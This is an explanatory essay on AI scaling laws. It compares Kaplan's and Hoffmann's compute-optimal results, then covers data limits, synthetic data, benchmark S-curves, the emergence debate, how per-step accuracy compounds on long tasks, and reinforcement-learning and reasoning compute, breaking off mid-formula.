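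The team trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and analysed them in three ways. First, it used all the training curves to find which model had the lowest loss at each level of compute. Second, it fixed nine compute budgets, trained models of many sizes on each, and fitted a parabola to find the best size. Third, it fitted the formula itself to all the final losses, with a method that gives outliers little weight. All three analyses suggested that when compute grows, model size and data should grow at about the same rate.

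They tested this advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, on the same compute budget as Gopher, an existing model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. The published constants give Gopher a size penalty of 0.05 and a data penalty of 0.25, for a total loss of 1.99. Chinchilla's penalties are 0.08 and 0.16, for a total of 1.94. Its smaller size raises the loss slightly, but its extra data lowers the loss by three times as much. Chinchilla also beat Gopher on nearly every test, including a large set of exam questions, where it got 67.6% right against Gopher's 60.0%.

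### Why the two papers disagreed

For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan's team recommended a model about 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann's team recommended increasing both roughly 3.2 times. The best model size grows as C^0.73 in Kaplan's paper and C^0.50 in Hoffmann's, where C is compute. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the recommended model sizes differ by a factor of about five.

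Hoffmann's team blamed the way Kaplan's team set the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan's team used the same long schedule for every model, so the rate had not yet been fully lowered when they recorded losses partway through. Those losses were worse than the ones shorter runs with their own schedules would have reached, which made training on small amounts of data look less effective than it is.

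Two later papers found other causes. Kaplan's team had left embedding parameters, a kind of lookup table for the vocabulary, out of the parameter count, which hardly matters for large models but matters a lot for tiny ones. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) simulated Hoffmann's formula at Kaplan's small model sizes without the embeddings and got an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78. They also trained five very small models and got 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

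Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's uncorrected result and then corrected the method one step at a time. On one of their two datasets, the exponent started at 0.84. Counting the compute in the model's last layer lowered it to 0.71, and shortening the warm-up, the opening phase in which the learning rate rises, lowered it to 0.60. Matching the learning-rate decay to each run, which was Hoffmann's explanation, only lowered it to 0.57. Tuning the batch size and other settings for each model size brought it to 0.50 without any learning-rate decay.

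Hoffmann's advice therefore held up, although the team's explanation for the disagreement was mostly wrong. The episode also shows how easily a well-fitting curve can mislead. Kaplan's uncorrected data fit a power law almost perfectly, but developers who relied on his results trained models that were too large for their training data.

### How fast the reducible loss falls

Hoffmann's formula contains no separate term for compute, but the effect of compute follows from it in three steps.

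For a fixed budget C, a larger model leaves fewer tokens, since D = C/(6N). Making the model 1% larger shrinks the size penalty by about a% of itself and raises the data penalty by about b% of itself. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Substituting C/(6N) for D and solving for N gives the best division of the budget:

N ∝ C^(b/(a+b)) and D ∝ C^(a/(a+b))

The size penalty is proportional to N^(−a), so it falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)). The data penalty is proportional to D^(−b), which gives exactly the same exponent. Their sum must fall at this rate too:

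L − E ∝ C^(−ab/(a+b))

With a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, the exponent is 0.0952/0.62, or 0.154. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−0.154), or 0.70, which leaves 49% of it after a hundredfold increase and 35% after a thousandfold increase. Halving the reducible loss takes about 90 times the compute.

The constants needed correcting. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from a published chart by reading each dot's position and converting its colour into a loss. The original formula fitted these points badly. One reason was that the exponent b had been rounded from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% for a typical dataset. The other was that the fitting program had stopped too early, as Hoffmann's team confirmed. The reported error margins were also so narrow that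 they would have required some 600,000 training runs.

The corrected constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. They give an exponent of 0.178, so about 66% of the reducible loss remains after a tenfold increase in compute, and halving that loss takes about 49 times the compute. They also imply an optimum of around 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio Chinchilla used. The original constants implied about 70, which conflicted with the team's other two methods.

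| Compute (FLOP) | Loss, Hoffmann's constants | Reducible part | Loss, corrected constants | Reducible part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1.91 | 0.221 | 1.96 | 0.143 |
| 10^25 | 1.85 | 0.155 | 1.91 | 0.095 |
| 10^26 | 1.80 | 0.109 | 1.88 | 0.063 |
| 10^27 | 1.77 | 0.077 | 1.86 | 0.042 |

These rows extend the formulas far beyond the models used to fit them, so they illustrate the shape of the curve and don't forecast any real system. With Hoffmann's constants, the three tenfold increases reduce the loss by 0.066, 0.046 and 0.032. Each gain is 70% of the one before and takes ten times as much additional compute, so the gain per extra FLOP falls about 14-fold at every step.

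In the corrected fit, each tenfold increase in compute removes a larger percentage of the reducible loss, which is the loss above the floor. But the floor is higher, so there is less loss left to remove, and the gain from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP is 0.048 instead of 0.066. The floor is the value at which the fitted curve would level off, and nobody has measured it directly. Raising it from 1.69 to 1.82 halves the reducible loss of a model with a loss of 1.95, from 0.26 to 0.13. Estimates of how much improvement remains are therefore much less certain than estimates of the gain from the next tenfold increase in compute.

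The exponent is also uncertain. Porian and colleagues fitted a curve with a floor to their own models and got an exponent of about 0.1, which would leave 79% of the loss above the floor after a tenfold increase in compute. Their largest model had only 901 million parameters, so this result probably deserves less weight for large runs, but it shows that the remaining share can differ from 66% or 70%.

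### Diminishing returns and steady years

Developers buy more compute each year. If compute grows by a constant factor, the reducible loss falls by a constant percentage. With fivefold annual growth, the reducible loss falls each year to 5^(−0.154), or 0.78, of its previous value, a 22% drop. The table also covers 2.5-fold growth, the rate at which chip supply has grown, and 1.4-fold growth, the rate Nesov expects if spending stops rising.

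| Yearly growth in training compute | Yearly fall in reducible loss, Hoffmann | Yearly fall, corrected | Years to halve it, Hoffmann | Years to halve it, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 22% | 25% | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 2.5-fold | 13% | 15% | 4.9 | 4.2 |
| 1.4-fold | 5% | 6% | 13.4 | 11.6 |

Accuracy can therefore improve steadily each year despite diminishing returns per FLOP, as long as compute keeps growing exponentially. This makes the claim of steady accuracy gains depend heavily on the claim that compute supply will keep growing. If growth slowed from fivefold to 1.4-fold a year, the loss would still fall, but three years of progress would take more than thirteen years.

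"Steady" here means that the reducible loss falls by the same percentage each year. If it started at 0.25 and compute grew fivefold each year for five years, the yearly reductions would be about 0.055, 0.043, 0.033, 0.026 and 0.020. The loss doesn't show which predictions improved, so it can't be used to tell whether users would notice the last reduction less than the first.

Developers also depart from the optimal split on purpose. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that 20 tokens per parameter is optimal only for minimising the loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on more text costs less to run afterwards. Olmo 3 had about 170 tokens per parameter. Under the corrected formula, the optimal model for the same compute would have about 100 billion parameters, three times as many as Olmo 3, but its predicted loss is only about 0.01 lower. Accepting the slightly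 higher loss is worthwhile for a model that needs a third of the compute to answer each question, but training this way uses up text much faster.

### When the data run out

At 20 tokens per parameter, the optimal amount of text grows with the square root of compute. A training run of 5×10^26 FLOP, the size of Grok 4's, would need about 40 trillion tokens. The run of 2×10^29 FLOP that Epoch AI considered feasible by 2030 would need about 800 trillion.

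*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho et al., 2022) forecast that training sets would reach the size of the entire stock of public human-written text between 2026 and 2032, or slightly earlier if developers overtrain their models. Epoch AI projected that by 2030 developers would have the equivalent of 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens, counting images, video and repeated text, which would allow training runs of 6×10^28 to 2×10^32 FLOP. The low end is too small for the run Epoch AI was considering, about 2×10^29 FLOP, and the high end would allow one a thousand times larger.

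In Hoffmann's formula, a hard limit on training text would fix D, and with it the data penalty B/D^b. Extra compute could then shrink only the size penalty, so even an infinitely large model would still have a loss of E + B/D^b. At the optimal split, the data penalty makes up a/(a+b) of the reducible loss, or 55% with Hoffmann's constants. A developer who ran out of text at that point could therefore remove at most 45% of the remaining reducible loss.

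| Compute since the data ran out | Reducible loss left if data had kept growing | Reducible loss left with data fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 70% | 75% |
| 100 times | 49% | 64% |
| 1,000 times | 35% | 59% |
| unlimited | 0% | 55% |

After a developer reaches the limit of available text, the first tenfold increase in compute is almost as useful as earlier ones, because a larger model still learns more from the same text. The shortage severely reduces the gains only after the second tenfold increase. A developer could therefore run short of text for a year or two with little visible effect on the loss.

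### Repeated and synthetic text

The obvious remedy is to use the same text more than once. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and colleagues, adjusts Hoffmann's formula for this by replacing the token count with an effective amount of data. If a model sees U unique tokens k times, the effective amount is

D′ = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−(k−1)/R))

where R sets how quickly repetition loses its value. As *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) explains, D′ can never exceed (1 + R) × U, however often the text is repeated. If R is 15, for example, four passes are worth about 3.7 times the unique text, nearly as good as new material, but a thousand passes are worth no more than 16 times.

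Repeating data can also make a model worse, which this formula doesn't account for. In *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on a fixed set of 5 billion tokens, and its loss got worse after three passes. A larger model has more room to memorise the text instead of learning general patterns from it.

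Better training methods can counter some of this. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combines repetition with stronger regularisation, which discourages memorising, and averages the predictions of several separately trained models. With 200 million tokens, its best method matched a baseline trained on 5.17 times as much data. Since data needs grow with the square root of compute, this saving would allow about 27 times more compute on the same data, or two more years of fivefold annual growth. The paper's scaling laws predict that the saving persists with more data, but applying them to a frontier dataset, which is some 200,000 times larger, is a very long extrapolation.

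Developers can also have a model write new training text, but the results depend strongly on what it writes. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compares more than 1,000 models and finds that, at larger data budgets, training on a mixture of one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds originals reached the same loss five to ten times faster than training on ordinary web text. Training on rephrased text alone was no faster. Mixtures with textbook-style material generated from scratch showed signs of "model collapse", in which training on generated text makes a model worse.

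A model can learn from paraphrases of text it already has. In the experiment with 5 billion tokens, the model that did the rewriting was the same size as the one in training and had seen only the same text, so it brought in no outside knowledge. Adding its rewrites still beat the best run on the originals alone, at every size Roberts and colleagues tried. The benefit may also grow with scale. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), synthetic text lowered loss by at least 0.06 more for a model with 1.5 billion parameters than for one with 300 million.

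These experiments suggest that the loss is unlikely to stop falling abruptly at the data limit, though they all used models and datasets far smaller than those at the frontier. More probably, developers will use part of their compute to generate training text, and the loss will fall somewhat more slowly than the formula for unlimited data predicts.

### The limits of the fits

A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to a particular set of models, and no accepted theory determines its form. *Skaling* (2026) tests a formula that combines model size and data differently from Hoffmann's. On one set of models, it cut the error in predictions by about two-thirds for larger models and by more than half for longer training. For the furthest extrapolations, it was hardly better than Hoffmann's. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports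 that formulas fitted to a narrow range of token-to-parameter ratios predict poorly outside it. This is a practical problem because developers now train models far from the optimal ratio.

The laws also assume that the data and training method stay the same. In the October 2026 experiments on rewriting, a model trained with 10^22 FLOP on ordinary educational web pages had a loss of 1.04 bits per byte on code. A model of the same size trained only on rewrites had a loss of 0.53. The rewriting model had been trained on better code, and some of what it learned passed into its rewrites. A curve fitted to the ordinary pages could not have predicted this improvement. Prediction can still work well with the right data. Roberts and colleagues included the share of rewrites in their formula, extended it to 33 times more compute, and came within 1.1% of the measured loss.

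Extrapolations like this have also worked inside companies, and OpenAI has published one for GPT-4. But they predict the average error on the next token, which covers punctuation and routine phrases as well as the steps of a proof. Kaplan and colleagues warned in 2020 that smooth improvement in this average might hide qualitative changes in ability. They compared the improvement to economic growth, whose smooth total doesn't show the particular inventions behind it.

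## Can small gains in accuracy add up to a leap in capability?

A benchmark score counts only the questions a model answers correctly, so it may not improve smoothly even when the loss does. The score also doesn't measure how much work a person can hand over to the model, and a small gain on a test can make a large difference on a long task.

### The S-shaped curve of test scores

As compute grows, scores on most benchmarks follow an S-shaped curve. A weak model is only guessing, so extra compute hardly changes its score. The score then climbs steeply as the model becomes able to answer more questions, and levels off once it can answer nearly all of them.

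Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, describe the curve with a simple formula:

−ln Q = A/C^α

Q is the share of correct answers after a correction for guessing, C is the training compute, and A and α are constants that differ between benchmarks. Take a test with four options per question and a model that scores 26%, just above the 25% expected from guessing. Suppose α is such that each tenfold increase in compute halves −ln Q. The score then rises to 33%, 49%, 67%, 81%, 90% and 95%, in steps of 7, 16, 18, 14, 9 and 5 points. Because −ln Q halves every time, the slow start and finish come only from expressing it as a percentage score.

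The Apple team fitted the formula to training runs of up to 6×10^21 FLOP and used it to predict the scores of runs up to 6.7 times larger. Across twelve benchmarks, the predictions missed by two points on average, and by 5.6 points on the worst, a set of school mathematics problems. These are good results, but the largest run used less than a ten-thousandth of Grok 4's estimated compute. The team also excluded runs that scored less than five points above chance from the fit, because those scores were too noisy. The formula can therefore predict how scores will change once they have started to rise, but not when they will start.

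### How much accuracy a tenfold increase buys

For models from 2023 and 2024, Epoch AI found that each tenfold increase in training compute was associated with a gain of about 12 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA's graduate-level science questions, and about 17 points on MATH Level 5, the hardest competition problems in MATH. The GPQA trend applies only above 10^24 FLOP. Below that, most models scored around chance, and some scored below it because they misunderstood the question format.

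At 12 points per tenfold increase in compute, accuracy rises about eight points a year if compute grows fivefold a year, and less than two points a year if compute grows 1.4-fold.

Individual models can score far above or below this trend. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model released about a year later, scored 42% with a twentieth of the compute. Newer models tend to have better data and methods as well as more compute, so compute alone would probably have added fewer than the 12 points.

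Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tried to allow for these differences by estimating how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute after post-training. They combined about 5,000 existing sets of results with tests of 2,400 more models, covering 2022 to 2026. At each level of compute, they estimated the score that only the best 2% of models exceed. An S-shaped curve fitted these upper limits well. At 10^24 FLOP, the limit was 83% on a test of following precise instructions, 56% on the broad exam questions of MMLU-Pro, 54% on MATH Level 5 and 42% on GPQA.

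They then checked whether the limits stayed put, by fitting the curve to the models of one period and testing it on those of the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. For these tests, a developer's compute gave a good idea of the best score within reach, which supports the forecast of steady gains. (The four periods ended in March 2025.)

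Mathematics was the main exception, because newer models kept exceeding the old limit. Between the earliest and latest dates in the data, the estimated best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. A 91-point rise with no change in size is hard to call a small step, although a 13-billion-parameter model can still take a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. When Zhang and colleagues measured against compute, the mathematics limit rose mostly at high levels of compute.

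Some of that rise could come from models having seen the questions in training. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in 90 results by comparing scores on AIME 2025, a newer contest, with scores on older MATH problems. Models released after the contest showed no statistically significant advantage on it beyond what their MATH scores would suggest. This comparison can't detect familiarity with the MATH problems, which were public before any of these models came out.

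### A wall or a full test?

*The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) argues that a tenfold increase in compute now adds only one or two points on MMLU-Pro, so scale alone won't lead to human-level general AI. Shukla draws an S-shaped curve with a ceiling near 95% through two models, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Anthropic's Claude 4.1.

The calculation has several problems. By the essay's own figures, a tenfold increase in compute adds about 12 points at 10^25 FLOP, 3 points at 10^26 and less than one point beyond 10^27, so the headline figure fits only a narrow range. Shukla puts Llama 3 70B at about 10^24 FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates nearly eight times as much and has no compute figure in its table for any Claude model. The essay also takes 0.34 from Hoffmann's formula as the exponent for compute, but there it is the exponent for model size, and the exponent for compute is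 about 0.15. The larger exponent makes errors shrink too quickly as compute grows, so the curve probably reaches its ceiling too soon.

The main difficulty, which better numbers wouldn't remove, is that any test stops measuring progress once scores are close to its ceiling. A model that scores 90% on a test with a ceiling of 95% can gain only five points, however much better it becomes. Faulty questions are one reason for such a ceiling. As Krajewski and colleagues note, several popular benchmarks contain ambiguous or mislabelled questions, so even a perfect model would score below 100%.

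If the models themselves had reached a limit, their scores would also level off on harder tests with plenty of room for improvement, but Shukla doesn't examine any. Scale still helps on MMLU-Pro when scores are well below the maximum. Zhang and colleagues found that larger open models kept a clear advantage over 13-billion-parameter ones, whose best scores were near 52%. Shukla's essay shows that MMLU-Pro has little left to measure in the best models, but it is weak evidence that those models have stopped improving. Shukla expects further progress from other sources, including better post-training and more reasoning when answering.

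### Do abilities appear suddenly?

The concern near the bottom of the curve is that an ability might appear without warning. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of abilities that large models had and smaller ones didn't. It calls them emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted them.

OpenAI's GPT-3 models, for example, scored close to zero on three-digit addition and subtraction over several orders of magnitude of compute, then improved sharply at about 2×10^22 FLOP. Google's LaMDA models did the same at about 10^23 FLOP, so the threshold depends on the model family as well as the task. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that its basic design was the cause, but Google's PaLM later beat chance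 with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) proposed that many of these jumps come from how researchers score answers. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and the model gets each digit right with the same probability, independently of the others. The chance of a fully correct answer is then that probability to the fifth power.

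| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all five right | Average number of wrong digits |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 2.5 |
| 70% | 17% | 1.5 |
| 90% | 59% | 0.5 |
| 98% | 90% | 0.1 |

A model's accuracy on each digit could rise smoothly with compute while its accuracy on whole answers stays near zero and then shoots up. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by the number of wrong digits, and the jump disappeared. The models improved gradually with size. The paper also used many more test questions, because a model that is right once in a thousand times usually scores zero on a test of only 100. With the larger test, even the small models were right more often than chance.

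They then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that had supplied many of the original examples. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures. One required an exact match with the correct text, and the other gave credit only if the model ranked the right option first.

This explanation of the arithmetic results is convincing, but it is mainly about whether jumps are predictable. Someone who needs a correct total can't use one with a wrong digit, so for that person the all-or-nothing score is the right measure and the jump is real, even if a researcher with a finer measure could have predicted it.

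Wei and colleagues had already raised this possibility in 2022. On six emergent tasks, they found that the loss on the correct answers fell while scores were still near chance. They doubted this was the whole explanation, because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where a model doesn't have to get a long string of tokens right.

Later evidence supports their doubt. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models during training on an English and a Chinese set of exam questions. Accuracy and two continuous measures, including the probability of the correct answer, began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain level. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training the same model from different random starting points can produce two distinct groups, one with an ability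 and one without it. The average over many runs then rises gradually even though individual runs jump. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures changed abruptly at the same moment in training, though only in small models.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, concludes that the choice of measure explains some reported jumps in capability but not all. That seems right, because many of the famous jumps were gradual improvements that looked sudden under a coarse score, but some abilities do form abruptly.

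### Why a single test is hard to forecast

A model's loss doesn't fully determine its score on multiple-choice questions, because the score also depends on the probabilities it gives the wrong options. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the only wrong option 3%, with the rest spread over words that aren't among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 6%. Its loss is lower because the probability of the correct answer has doubled, but the wrong option is still 1.5 times as likely, so the score doesn't change.

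Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, measured this effect in five families of models. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer was strongly correlated with compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer with the wrong options, the share fell to about 40%. Marking each answer as right or wrong weakened the correlation further, and the Brier score, a continuous measure that the 2023 paper had used to make jumps disappear, didn't restore it. This may also explain why some continuous measures stay flat while the loss is falling.

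Accuracy often does not improve smoothly with scale. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. On the others, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, showed no trend, were too noisy to interpret or improved suddenly. The details of an experiment also mattered. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, were erratic in one project but followed a clean curve in another that used a different number of answer options.

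Apple's accurate predictions, which seem to contradict these results, were made under different conditions. The Apple team mostly kept to one training recipe, chose well-known benchmarks and fitted only runs that scored clearly above chance. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also describes evidence that loss tracks capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same. A developer can keep the data the same within one project, but the forecast has to hold across the industry, where data and methods change with every generation.

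Averages are also easier to predict than the individual results behind them. Krajewski and colleagues write that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's average result on a set of coding problems from models trained with a thousandth of the compute, although results on individual problems didn't always follow the trend.

### How small gains compound

Long tasks are where small gains in accuracy matter most. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, consider a task made up of many steps, each of which the model gets right with probability p. They assume for the moment that steps are independent and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing t steps is then p^t, and the number of steps H that a model can finish with probability s is

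H = ln s / ln p

For a 50% chance of success and 99% accuracy per step, H is 0.693/0.01005, or 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy, it is 693.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Improving accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would add less than one point to a test score, but it would make the feasible task ten times as long. The length of tasks a model can finish can therefore grow rapidly while its accuracy barely rises. The last column shows that reliable work is much harder. If a task requires a 99% chance of success, the model can attempt only about a seventieth as many steps.

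Compounding alone doesn't produce a leap, though. When errors are rare, the task length H is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, task length doubles at the same intervals. Even for a job of fixed length, whether 50 steps or 5,000, the error rate must fall about 22-fold for success to rise from 10% to 90%. Task length would depart from its exponential trend only if the error rate suddenly began to fall faster.

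Sinha and colleagues connect their formula with METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete doubled about every seven months. Under the formula, errors per step would have to halve every seven months to produce that growth. If compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 2.6-fold in seven months, and the scaling laws in the previous section imply that the reducible loss falls by only 13–15%. Either errors on these tasks fall much faster than the average loss, or most of the growth in task length comes from something other than pretraining compute.

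### What happens in a long task

The experiments used a task simple enough to test only whether the model could stay accurate over many steps. The model received a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of several common words. At every turn it got one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total. It needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own.

Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters, without letting them reason before answering. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first step, and larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. This supports the main argument, because a single-step test would have shown hardly any difference between them. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% success rate within 15 turns. By the formula, that implies an accuracy of at most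 95.5% per step, well below its accuracy on the first step.

Accuracy per step fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers edited the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors the record contained, the more new ones the model made. Models with over 200 billion parameters handled 100 turns of correct history almost perfectly, but even they got worse when the history contained mistakes.

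When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer in their thinking mode, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning had trained these models to produce a correct result rather than a likely continuation of the text. Another possible reason is that the models no longer had access to their earlier reasoning, so they worked out each turn afresh.

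A second experiment gave models many words at once and recorded the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held exactly, GPT-5 would have been right on 99.99% of steps and Claude 4 Sonnet on 99.95%, so a gap of 0.04 percentage points would produce a fivefold difference in length. The formula is only a rough guide here, since a model can add up parts of a list separately instead of one number after another.

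In some real tasks, a model can correct its mistakes. A coding assistant, for example, can run its code, find that it fails and try again. If a model errs on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it can complete 693 steps instead of 69. Better checking can therefore help as much as a tenfold cut in mistakes. Sinha and colleagues counted any mistake as a failure, so their results don't include this benefit. They also acknowledge that doing well on their task is necessary for long real-world work but not sufficient.

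Errors can also cluster in certain kinds of task. A model might make no errors on half of its tasks and get 98% of steps right on the other half. Its average would be 99%, as in the table, but it would complete at least half of its tasks at any length. It would manage about 25 steps at 80% success, only slightly more than the 22 for independent errors. Models with the same average accuracy can therefore perform very differently on long tasks, depending on where their errors fall.

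### When a smooth score hides a jump

When the work resembles the test, steady gains in accuracy bring steady gains in capability. If a company uses a model to sort thousands of separate messages, a gain of one percentage point means one fewer mistake per hundred messages, and no particular score brings a sudden jump. Progress on long tasks is almost as regular if errors are spread evenly through them, but the length of task a model can complete grows by equal ratios instead of equal amounts.

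Average accuracy per step stops predicting success on a whole job when the model usually fails at one necessary step. Suppose a job has 100 steps, and a model gets 99 of them right 99.9% of the time and the other right only 1% of the time. It completes the job in about 0.9% of attempts. If a new model gets the hard step right 90% of the time and is otherwise the same, it completes the job in about 82% of attempts, although its average accuracy per step has risen by less than a point, from 98.9% to 99.8%. Scores on a benchmark that averages over many skills would barely change. Abilities that form abruptly matter most in this situation, because a model may be failing at many different jobs for lack of the same skill.

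A change of method can have the same effect by suddenly reducing errors across all the steps. In the adding task, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps when it had to answer immediately, while R1, its thinking version, completed more than 100.

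## What does compute buy when it is spent on reasoning?

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, built R1 from the same pretrained model as V3, so R1's lead in the adding task came from two newer uses of compute rather than from more pretraining. These were reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and longer or repeated reasoning when answering.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

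*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest published set of experiments on how reinforcement learning improves with compute. The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, and most of them trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems.

In each training step, the model attempts 48 problems 16 times each, for a total of 768 attempts. Each attempt can use up to 12,288 tokens for reasoning and another 2,048 for the solution. A program scores every attempt, and the algorithm compares each score with the average for the same problem. Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and four of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so the right attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones are 0.25 below. The algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the tokens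 in the right attempts more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely.

If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a pretrained model that already succeeds some of the time. The feedback is also sparser than in pretraining, where every token provides a correction. Here, an attempt of up to 14,000 tokens yields a single score.

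Khatri and colleagues used some GPUs to generate the attempts and others to update the parameters, and either group can sit idle waiting for the other. Streaming new parameters to the generating GPUs as soon as they were ready cut the idle time. With streaming, the model improved faster but levelled off at about the same score.

### A ceiling that depends on the method

Khatri and colleagues found that an S-shaped curve fits the results better than the power laws of pretraining:

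R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate, the share of attempts that correctly solve problems held out of training, and R₀ is its starting value. C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. A is the pass rate's ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The best method in the study had a ceiling of 61%. The table combines that ceiling with invented values for the rest: R₀ = 31%, M = 2,000 GPU-hours and B = 1.

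| Reinforcement learning (GPU-hours) | Pass rate | Gain from the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33.7% | |
| 2,000 | 46.0% | 12.3 points |
| 20,000 | 58.3% | 12.3 points |
| 200,000 | 60.7% | 2.4 points |

A developer who stopped at 20,000 hours would see two equal gains and might expect a third. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) argues that across the field, the plateau usually lies beyond most training budgets. Several research teams therefore fit a straight line in the logarithm of compute rather than a curve that levels off. Both formulas fitted that paper's data almost perfectly. Predictions for mathematics held up well at up to twice the compute, but those for coding and planning were less dependable.

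In some tests, the S-shaped curve has predicted results beyond the data it was fitted to. Khatri and colleagues fitted it to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run, and it closely predicted the next 50,000. For a larger model, a fit to 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. These extrapolations are short compared with the thousandfold ones that OpenAI made for GPT-4's pretraining.

The ceiling depends on the method, the model and the training problems. For example, the GPUs generating answers and the GPUs updating the model ran slightly different software, so they computed slightly different probabilities for each token. Calculating the model's last layer at 32-bit precision reduced the mismatch and raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. If the fitted curves are right, the uncorrected method could not have reached 61% with any amount of compute. Several popular refinements, by contrast,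 changed how quickly the model improved but barely changed the ceiling.

Model size matters even more. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that the larger model in these experiments matched and then passed the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. A developer that has reached the ceiling can therefore still improve by pretraining a bigger model, which requires more chips, or by finding a better method, which may require few additional chips.

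### Longer answers and repeated attempts

Generating a token takes about two floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter, a third of what training on one takes. A model with 32 billion parameters needs about 1.3×10^13 FLOP to answer directly in 200 tokens, and about a hundred times as much if it first writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning. Briski writes that hard questions can take over 100 times the compute of a single quick answer. The model can use the extra tokens to store intermediate results, check them and try another approach.

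Repeated attempts use compute differently. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and a perfect checker picks out any correct answer, its chance of success after k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

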